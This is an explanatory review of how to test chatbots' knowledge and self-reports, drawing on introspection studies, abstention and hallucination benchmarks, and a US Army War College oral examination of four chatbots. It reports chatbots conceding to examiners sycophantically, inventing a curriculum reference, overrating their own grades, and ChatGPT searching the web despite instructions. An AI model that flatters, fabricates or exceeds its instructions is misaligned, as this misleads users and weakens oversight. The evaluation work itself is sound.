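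A raw score can make a model look better than it is. If a type of change alters a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on the model's overall behaviour, such as its most common outcome. They call the difference skill. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147, which is better than the simple rule but well below the nominal maximum of 1. That gap overstates the model's shortfall, because a model can't gain more than 0.05 where the simple rule already scores 0.95.

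The researchers then trained three smaller models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, by rewarding self-reports that matched recorded behaviour. They took the training examples from about 100 datasets, excluding the four collections used for testing. Average skill rose in all three models. Training a Llama model on one type of question often helped with other types, though unevenly. Training only on long conversations improved two of the three models but made the Qwen model worse. Training can therefore make self-reports more accurate, but a chatbot trained to predict changes in its arithmetic may not report accurately on its knowledge of military history.

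### Evidence for introspection

A model could predict its own behaviour well without examining its internal processes. It might know how language models usually behave, or be good at judging which prompts are confusing. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't claim to have given their models privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal processes that an outside observer lacks. When the trained models predicted one another's behaviour, the results were mixed. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but in a comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS on one type of question, a model did have an advantage in predicting itself. General ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whose behaviour a model was predicting.

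An established way to look for introspection is to compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and trained other models to make the same predictions using the same record of behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection. This design can detect that a model has information about itself that the other model failed to learn from the record, but it can't show what that information is or how the model obtains it.

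The advantage was also limited. For some properties, mostly of longer answers, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by briefly simulating its own answer, which would be hard for a long one. The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. The training also did not clearly improve their results on a separate test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. That test is closer to asking a chatbot whether armed forces use it, and the result gives no reason to think the chatbot could answer by introspection.

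Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied a stricter comparison to 21 open models. They chose grammar and word prediction because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of these directly from the probabilities it assigns to text. For example, they can check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, then ask it which sentence is grammatical and compare its reply with the probabilities. If the model introspects, its replies should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. Song and Mahowald found no evidence that they did.

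This result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues' result, since they studied different behaviour in models they had trained for the purpose. But it suggests another explanation for some apparent introspection. A model's replies may match its own behaviour because both draw on the same knowledge, and a very similar model with that knowledge will then match almost as well. The stricter test could still miss a weak form of introspection, because the more alike two models are, the less room there is for a difference between them.

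Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a different design in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept into a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. Because the experimenter causes the internal change and nothing in the text reveals it, this design can detect a real link between an internal state and a report. But the change is artificial, so a positive result doesn't establish that the model consults its internal states when a user asks an ordinary question. Lindsey also co-wrote a later paper on the same ability, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), so it isn't an independent replication.

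If models have some introspective ability, it is probably narrow and unreliable, and a user can't tell from the wording of a self-report whether the model used that ability at all.

### Accuracy and willingness to decline

Many users care most about whether the chatbot declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measured this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and a Gemini model marked the answers. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

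The test follows the argument for penalising errors. It gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a partly right answer or for declining:

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The letters stand for the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and unanswered (a) questions. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", i/(p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the correct answers. When the test began, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, but it had answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, so it got about 49 per cent of all the questions wrong.

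The company replaced the first version in October 2026 with one that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The newer figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the others come from Jackson and colleagues. Some of the shares are calculated from the published scores, and a row may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

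| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | first | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | first | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | first | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but it had a better net score because it declined to answer so often. Among the newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives less than a quarter as many wrong ones as Claude Fable. Gemini is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who will check every answer against the manual might reasonably prefer Claude Fable.

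Models have improved greatly on this test. When it launched in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. But accuracy and restraint haven't always improved together. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis, but its net score was only 20, so it must have got about 37 per cent of the questions wrong.

A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of how much a model knows. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 1 per cent. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth when the test launched. Press reports sometimes confuse the two measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely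 to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, at 4 per cent against Carbon's 11. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

None of the six domains in this test is military, and none of the other experiments tested military knowledge. Their results may not apply to military questions, because the ranking of models changed even between civilian domains. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was the most reliable in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Military questions would also make the scores harder to interpret, because the test counts both refusals and admissions of ignorance as unanswered. A chatbot that refused many questions about weapons could therefore appear to be good at recognising what it doesn't know.

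## How the way of asking changes the answer

A model's score on a knowledge test also depends on how the testers ask their questions. Researchers use the term elicitation for the choice of questions and the conditions for answering them. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure what models know. For their test, LAMA, they turned facts from databases into sentences with a missing word, then measured how highly a model ranked the right word among the words in a fixed list.

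Wording affects how well a model answers. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession". A model that fails to complete this awkward sentence may do better with "Obama worked as a ___". A LAMA score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model knows, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) points out. Researchers raised the scores of BERT, an early Google model, by trying a range of wordings. A score could also make a model look too good. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) lists later criticisms, including that some answers were easy to guess from a name and that models became inconsistent when researchers reworded or negated a statement.

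### Stored facts and recalled facts

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, but a single question can still miss a lot of what they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To check whether it could recall the fact without that help, they asked about it in both directions. For example, to test the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, one can ask where Oasis first played, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

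Each direction had two wordings, and each model answered every question eight times. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it was right more than half the time on each of the four versions. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11 or 12 per cent.

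Recall failed more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages as from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 85 per cent of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63 per cent from the obscure ones. A chatbot that fails on a minor Army regulation may therefore still have the regulation stored, so letting it reason first is worth trying. Wikipedia is probably a favourable case, though, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training.

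The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Rewording the question had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. Those comparisons used only two wordings and measured overall results across many facts, so rewording could still change individual answers if the gains and losses cancelled out. But a tester with time for only one variation should probably reverse the question rather than reword it.

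In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The model only has to recognise the answer, which is easier than producing it, and with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The order of the options can also affect the result. In an experiment by Ding, cited in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), shuffling the options lowered accuracy from 50 to 29 per cent. Calderon and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position exactly twice in eight attempts.

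A model can store an answer yet never give it, however often one asks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three small open models and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The recorded answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. It sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

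Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one got the higher score. The Volvo example had two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly. On average, the classifier found 40 per cent more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

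The most common of 1,000 answers to the same question was right 22.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the 21.2 per cent for a single answer made of the likeliest words. But for 44 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 1,000 answers was right. Someone who keeps asking until the chatbot gets it right will therefore overestimate what it can reliably tell them.

A cue is another way to bring out a fact that a model has trouble recalling. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes giving a model only the first word fragment of the right answer, and comparing the result with fragments that begin wrong answers of the same type. This comparison is needed because the cue also hints at the answer. A user who writes "It starts with M, doesn't it?" gives the same kind of hint without a comparison to show its effect.

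### Open requests and repeated answers

An open request, such as "Tell me what you know about Army doctrine", gives the tester the least control over what the reply covers, so an omission doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact. The reply also contains many claims, which may vary widely in quality. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write encyclopedia passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, and marked all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27 per cent were accurate. GPT-3 is obsolete and that share is no guide to current models, but the paper's method for finding the faulty sentences is still in use.

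They reasoned that a model which knows a subject should give similar accounts of it each time, while invented details should vary. They generated 20 further passages on each subject, with the random choice of words switched on. In the most successful version, a language model judged whether each passage supported a given sentence from the original. The sentence's score was the share of passages that didn't support it. A sentence that only five of the 20 passages supported would score 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

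This version scored 93 on a measure of how well a method picks out faulty sentences, where random guessing scored 73 and a perfect method would score 100. Using four extra passages instead of 20 made only a small difference when the researchers ranked whole passages. The scores' correlation with the human marks rose from 0.78 when the judge used GPT-3's own passages to 0.86 when it used the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

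Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a related method for answers to single questions. They were looking for what they call confabulations: false answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of words. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times in separate runs. The researchers used ten.
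2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A language model can do the sorting.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simpler version, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

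where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of the answers in group k. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even when all ten are wrong.

The standard version also uses the model's word probabilities, which chatbot users can't normally see, but the simpler one did about as well. The result depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although both were acceptable. Publication dates of manuals could easily cause the same false alarm.

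Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model its answers and taking the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence scored 0.70. The researchers also tested 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. They turned each claim into questions, had GPT-4 answer them afresh, and measured how much the answers varied. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got poor results when they asked models to state a probability or a score, so asking a model for its confidence is a weak substitute for asking the question again.

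Later tests have given mixed results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tried the method on small models in three subjects. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that comparing the words in the answers did about as well, but the two models it tested got so few questions right (at most 12 of 200) that the comparison is very uncertain. *BEACON* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports a low figure on its own question set. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested errors that varied between attempts separately from errors that the model repeated every time.

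| Study | Questions or errors | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | five question sets, averaged | 0.79 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | trivia | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | life sciences | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | medicine | 0.65 to 0.77 |
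| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | trivia, two models | 0.69 and 0.89 |
| *BEACON* | its own question set | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | errors that varied | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Tan and colleagues | errors repeated every time | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The last row partly follows from how Tan and colleagues defined the errors. They counted an error as repeated only if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first, so its entropy had to be close to zero, and no method based on variation could have detected it. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which also proposes a rival method, reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced his paper, Farquhar also warned that the method won't catch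 a model that makes consistent mistakes.

Unanimous answers are even harder to interpret when a chatbot reasons before answering. Althoubi tested models from the Qwen3 family, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, and calculated how likely two wrong answers to the same question were to agree. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. On a set of hard science questions with four options, for example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model. The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned, so reasoning is still useful, but ten matching answers from a reasoning chatbot are weaker evidence than they seem.

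If most of a chatbot's training text follows a superseded manual, it may give the old rule ten times out of ten. Asking a second model can help catch the error. A larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer. But two models that both learned from the old edition could still agree on the old rule.

### Questions about things that do not exist

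A tester can find out whether a chatbot makes things up by asking about something invented, for example, "What happens in the concordance step of the military decision-making process?" This process is the Army's published method for planning an operation, and it has no concordance step. A good reply would point this out, or at least state that the model has no information about such a step.

A tester who asks about an invented item must be sure it doesn't exist. A made-up exercise name might belong to a real exercise that nobody has publicised. It is safer to invent a detail of a published procedure, because anyone can check the whole procedure. The tester also needs to ask about real but obscure items, because a chatbot that denies knowledge of everything would pass a test that contained only invented ones.

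Before Brzezinka changed Gemma-4-12B's familiarity signal, the model declined most questions about unknown names, but also roughly a quarter of those about well-known ones. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of its ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge than the first rate alone.

### Leading questions and "Are you sure?"

The question about the concordance step is also leading, because it assumes the step exists. A neutral version would ask whether the process has such a step. If a chatbot answers the neutral version correctly but describes the step when the question assumes it, the problem is probably sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. If it gets both wrong, it may not know the process.

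A misleading statement can change an answer that a model would otherwise get right. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, this happened to GPT-5.5 on the school mathematics problem. The model had predicted that the statement would make no difference, so asking a chatbot whether it is easily led is no substitute for testing it. One way to test it is to ask the same question in three new conversations: once neutrally, once with a hint towards the right answer and once with a hint towards a wrong one.

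Asking "Are you sure?" suggests that something is wrong, without hinting at the right answer. A changed answer may then be a correction, a concession to the user or chance. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time, a second 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent, two separate answers will differ 54 per cent of the time without any pressure. A tester should therefore compare how often the answer changes after "Are you sure?" with how often it changes when the tester asks the original question again in a new conversation.

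The effect of a challenge also depends on which answers change. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right and, when challenged, changes 30 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. It loses 21 right answers, and if three of the nine changed wrong answers become right, its accuracy falls from 70 to 52 per cent. Because right and wrong answers change at the same rate, the user learns nothing about which were wrong. The challenge would have been useful if the chatbot had changed mostly its wrong answers. People who challenge a chatbot only when they already know it is wrong never see it change right answers.

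Pressure from a questioner can produce an admission just as it can produce a factual answer, which is a reason for caution about the concessions that chatbots made to examiners at the US Army War College in 2026. The question "You don't really know much about doctrine, do you?" invites agreement. A more neutral way to find out is to ask the chatbot questions about doctrine.

### Recording refusals

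An evaluator should record "I don't know" as an abstention and "I can't help with that" as a refusal, with a third category for replies that could be either. The record should include the chatbot's exact words, because the reason it gives is a self-report and may be mistaken. After a refusal, the evaluator should move on to another question, because a test of doctrine knowledge doesn't require any subject the chatbot won't discuss.

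How one counts abstentions and refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose a chatbot gets 30 of 50 questions right and 8 wrong, abstains on 5 and refuses 7. It answered 60 per cent of all the questions correctly, and 70 per cent of those it did not refuse. If it had answered the refused questions, its score would have been between 60 and 74 per cent, depending on how many of them it got right. Abstentions should stay in the total, because the user can't get those answers from the chatbot. Calderon and colleagues left unanswered questions out of their grades, which made little difference because such replies were rare. For a chatbot that gave eight right answers, two wrong ones and 90 abstentions, the same rule would give a grade of 80 per cent.

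### A questioning procedure

The military decision-making process suits a short test because the Army publishes it and it isn't secret. The steps below take an hour or two per chatbot.

1. Write the questions before opening the chatbot, and take the answers from the current edition. Include well-known points, obscure ones and a few invented ones, and choose facts that are hard to guess.
2. Switch off search, and any memory of earlier chats. Start a new conversation for every question and every repetition, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
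3. Begin with an open request: "What do you know about the Army's military decision-making process?" Ask it three times and keep the replies for checking claim by claim.
4. Ask specific questions in both directions, such as "Which step comes directly after mission analysis?" and "Which step comes directly before course of action development?" Ask each one ten times, group the answers by meaning and count the groups. Try one rewording as well.
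5. Where the answers were wrong, offer four options in shuffled order. Mark the result as recognition, separately from recall.
6. Ask about the invented items, first neutrally and then in a form that assumes they exist.
7. Choose some answers that were right and some that were wrong. In each of those conversations ask for a probability, then "Are you sure?", and stop there.
8. Switch search on and repeat the specific questions. Save the pages the chatbot used and note which edition each one comes from.

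Results with search need a separate column because they measure the whole service, including its choice of documents. Even BERT did significantly better on LAMA when researchers supplied a relevant passage. If users can't switch off search, the test can't establish what the model knows by itself.

The record of each answer should include the name and version of the model, the service, the date and time, the settings for search, reasoning and memory, the full wording of the question and the complete reply. It should also include failed and repeated attempts, since reporting only the best of ten answers is misleading. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the hard science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed, but the figure is hard to interpret because the students who ran the tests had not logged the exact model versions. Testers should also check that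 the settings took effect. Althoubi cites a study by Bahuguna in which a provider accepted the instruction to switch reasoning on or off and then ignored it.

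## Examinations of military knowledge

The US Army War College teaches strategy to senior officers for ten months, and its students take an oral examination after their core courses. In early 2026, faculty members gave the same examination to four chatbots. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four passed. They call the exercise MilBench, a name that an unrelated Army test framework had already used in 2024.

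### The War College examination

Students see a list of 12 questions in advance, and the examiners choose three of them on the day. The student answers each question for about five minutes and then takes ten minutes of follow-up questions, which can go in any direction. Students may not consult any books. The examiners grade strategic thinking, communication, and how well the student integrates concepts from the courses. To pass, a student needs at least a B in each.

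Three panels, made up of eight faculty volunteers in total, examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March. Every panel examined all four chatbots in voice mode. Each session began with the same prompt and used two or three questions from the official list. The examiners then improvised as they would with a student, asking for theories and historical examples and challenging weak claims. They graded independently before deliberating.

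The examiners gave the chatbots no syllabus, readings or other course materials, but the models may already have been trained on some of this material. The marking guide for strategic thinking, for example, quotes a book from the War College's own press, and a model's training text may well include such books.

The table gives the results on the college's grade scale, where a B is 3.00, an A is 4.00 and an A-plus is 4.33.

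| Model | Mean grade | Lowest to highest | Number of grades | Typical opening answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | 3.33 to 4.33 | 16 | long and structured, up to 10 minutes |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B-plus) | 2.67 to 3.67 | 15 | about 30 seconds, correct but thin |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B-plus) | 3.00 to 3.67 | 13 | strong at first, later in clipped fragments |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B-plus) | 3.00 to 3.67 | 13 | strong at first, later repetitive |

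ChatGPT's lowest grade was 2.67, a B-minus, which is unsatisfactory under the marking guide. Boyce and colleagues passed any chatbot whose combined grade was high enough, and they acknowledge that it may have failed a single category. A student who got a B-minus from the panel in one category would have to retake the examination. ChatGPT might also have passed under the students' rule, because the B-minus may have come from one examiner rather than the whole panel, but the published grades don't show which.

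The faculty also caught factual errors. ChatGPT described the outdated Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current acquisition process. When an examiner asked Gemini to name the Joint Operating Concept and the Army's operational concept, it gave "multidomain operations" as the joint concept, but the right answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. ChatGPT also made up a reference to the War College curriculum, although its instructions stated that it had no access to the course materials.

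An examiner who hadn't kept up with changes in acquisition would have missed ChatGPT's mistake on the subject. The examiners marked a conversation as it happened, and the rubric has no separate grade for factual accuracy, so the published errors are the ones somebody noticed. Readers can't work out from them what share of the chatbots' statements were false.

### Self-grades, admissions and concessions

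The examination includes a rare direct comparison between a chatbot's opinion of its own military knowledge and the opinion of people qualified to judge it. When an examiner asked Gemini to grade itself, it gave an A, an A and an A-minus. The faculty gave it a B, a B and a B-plus. On the college's scale the two averages are

$$\frac{4.00+4.00+3.67}{3} \approx 3.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.00+3.00+3.33}{3} \approx 3.11$$

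Gemini therefore overrated itself by about 0.78 points, more than two steps on a scale where one step separates a B from a B-plus. Its grade for itself was close to the mean grade Claude earned. If both sets of grades are in the same order, Gemini also gave itself its lowest grade in the category where the faculty gave it their highest. Its inflated self-grade resembles the overconfidence researchers have measured on general tasks, but a single exchange isn't enough to establish how often Gemini overrates itself or by how much. Boyce and colleagues report no self-grades for the other three chatbots.

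The examiners' own forecasts were more accurate. Before the sessions, they predicted grades from B-plus to A-minus, close to the results. The comparison isn't quite fair to Gemini, because the examiners also gave the grades, and an examiner who expects a B-plus may be more inclined to award one.

Claude described itself accurately when it declined to claim military service it had not performed. It explained that a false claim would undermine the ethical principles under discussion, and this answer helped it earn the highest communication grades of the exercise. But the answer only required Claude to know that it is a computer program, not which parts of military doctrine it has learned badly.

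All four chatbots tended to give way when an examiner challenged them. When one examiner objected to an error in a plan, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." When the faculty told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational, it agreed at once and promised to move away from tactical detail. Boyce and colleagues see this as a weakness that could matter in high-stakes decisions, but add that some students also give way under pressure.

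Their examples don't show how serious the weakness is, because they don't include how often a chatbot abandoned a correct answer. A chatbot can also evidently agree with objections without changing its approach. Once ChatGPT had settled on a line of argument, the faculty found it hard to steer it elsewhere, and one panel noticed that it kept returning to deterrence theory.

Some chatbots named current adversaries only when pressed. Gemini's answers described Chinese activities in detail but left out the word "China" until an examiner pressed for it. ChatGPT gave only historical examples of adversaries until the examiners told it to use current ones. Claude and Grok named China without prompting.

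### How far to trust the grades

All eight examiners knew that they were grading AI systems, and the direction in which this biased their grades is unclear. One examiner who used chatbots only occasionally said that they exceeded expectations, while frequent users rated them below average. Another examiner's grades averaged in the A range, but in the survey afterwards the same examiner predicted below-average to failing grades. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts, which would remove much of this problem.

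The examiners weren't fully independent of the researchers. When a panel asked about the thinkers behind US counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq, Claude mentioned John Nagl, one of the report's three authors, who was apparently sitting on the panel. Another examiner, Chase Metcalf, co-wrote a war-gaming study that the report cites to support its conclusions. Such overlap is normal for a small pilot at one college, but it is a reason to have people with no stake in the result repeat the examinations.

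The sessions also differed in length, from 15 minutes to an hour. ChatGPT answered three questions in less than 20 minutes. With one panel, Claude spoke for nine or ten minutes before the first follow-up, while the other chatbots usually finished in under a minute. The examiners had far more material from Claude, and they may have rewarded the depth of its answers, which would be fair, or just their length. Long answers also give examiners more chances to find mistakes, so the length could have raised or lowered Claude's grades.

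Boyce and colleagues report that differences as large as those between the four models would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their test treats 58 grades as separate observations (the published table adds up to 57). But grades from the same session are not independent, because an examiner who gives three grades bases them all on one conversation, which the rest of the panel also heard. It is more cautious to count each panel once. All three panels gave Claude their best grades. If panels picked a favourite among four chatbots at random, all three would pick the same one with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent. Claude was probably the strongest candidate, given its lead of 0.60 points, but the evidence is much weaker than the published statistic suggests. The order of the other three is uninformative, since Boyce and colleagues found no significant differences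 between them.

The grades reflect the voice services as well as the models behind them. Background noise and interruptions disrupted the chatbots, and Gemini's voice became deeper and more garbled after 10 to 15 minutes. In one round ChatGPT searched the internet several times despite instructions not to, so not all of its answers were closed-book.

Newer versions have replaced all four models, and the grades may not apply to them. The researchers have published their prompt, marking guide, surveys and analysis script, so another college could examine the current versions in the same way.

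### Written tests

With a written test, evaluators can ask every model hundreds of questions in the same form. Ruiz and Sell built one such test, TRAC MilBench, at the Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) to test TRACLM, a series of small models they had trained further on Army publications. They describe it in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024).

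Three more tests appeared in 2026. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which set out when a force may use weapons) and professional ethics. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives models anonymised situations from past conflicts and assesses whether the plans they write are sound and lawful. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a September study, covers doctrine and defence news.

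| Test | Source of the questions | Who checked them | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC MilBench (Ruiz and Sell) | 577 questions from West Point and staff-college tests, and 40,000 language exercises from an older military collection | automatic filters for the exercises; the researchers acknowledge remaining flaws | 31% and 73% on the 577 questions |
| ARMOR 2025 (Johns and colleagues) | 519 questions that Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted from three official texts | people compared every question with its source | 81% and 95% |
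| WARBENCH (Li and colleagues) | 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 | two military law experts for each scenario | 31% and 92% for legal compliance |
| SALUTE (Park and colleagues) | 2,638 open and 973 multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model drafted from public doctrine and official news | GPT-5 checked all of them; five practitioners audited 400 | 63% and 92% on multiple choice |

TRACLM is now of historical interest, but its results show how much scores depend on what a test measures. Ruiz and Sell built the third version from Mistral 7B, a small general model. They collected over 4,300 unclassified Army documents, used a larger model to turn them into about 500,000 questions with answers, and trained Mistral 7B on these and about 300,000 general examples. The three generations of TRACLM scored 31, 58 and 70 per cent on the West Point and staff-college questions. Llama 3 8B, a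 general model of similar size without the Army training, scored 73 per cent.

TRACLM's third version had the best average across all the tests, mainly because of its score on one language exercise. The models had to judge whether one sentence correctly follows another, and TRACLM got 86 per cent right against Llama's 59. Ruiz and Sell say their tasks came from doctrine and assessments, and TRACLM was trained on doctrine, so its score may reflect familiarity with the prose more than an understanding of its content.

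The same version of TRACLM had learned the Army's principles of sustainment from Army manuals and could list them perfectly, but it answered certain prompts with the confident statement that OpenAI had created it. Ruiz and Sell traced this mistake to the general examples, which were someone else's chatbot data. They had not cleaned this data, and it contained such statements.

The scores on ARMOR 2025 are high. Each question has three options, so guessing would get a third of them right, but even GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT, got 90 per cent. Johns and colleagues write that they tested 21 models, though their table of scores lists 20. The top ten all scored between 93.3 and 95.4 per cent. With 519 questions, a score near 95 per cent has a standard error of about one point, so users can learn very little from the ranking among these ten.

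The questions may also be easier than they look. In a sample question on civilian harm, one wrong option forbids any attack that might kill a civilian, another permits such attacks without restriction, and the right option is the moderate one, with conditions. In all three sample questions in the paper, the right answer is also the longest. Three questions are too few to show that the whole test has this flaw, but if it does, a model could do well by choosing the longest option. Park and colleagues told GPT-5 to look for this kind of clue when it screened SALUTE's questions.

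Few models refused any questions on ARMOR 2025. A Qwen model refused the most, at 9 questions, or 1.7 per cent. Johns and colleagues counted every reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, which would include badly formatted answers. They had also reviewed the questions to keep out violence. On WARBENCH, whose scenarios involve armed conflict, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 8 per cent. A model's refusal rate on one military test is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

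Because a plan has no single right answer, Li and colleagues had three military law experts break legal principles down into checklists, which three language models then applied to each plan. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the models agreed with human experts in 89 per cent of cases on average when they used the checklists, and in 71 per cent when they didn't. The three models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine under test. Majority voting limits any tendency of a model to favour its own plans, but doesn't remove it.

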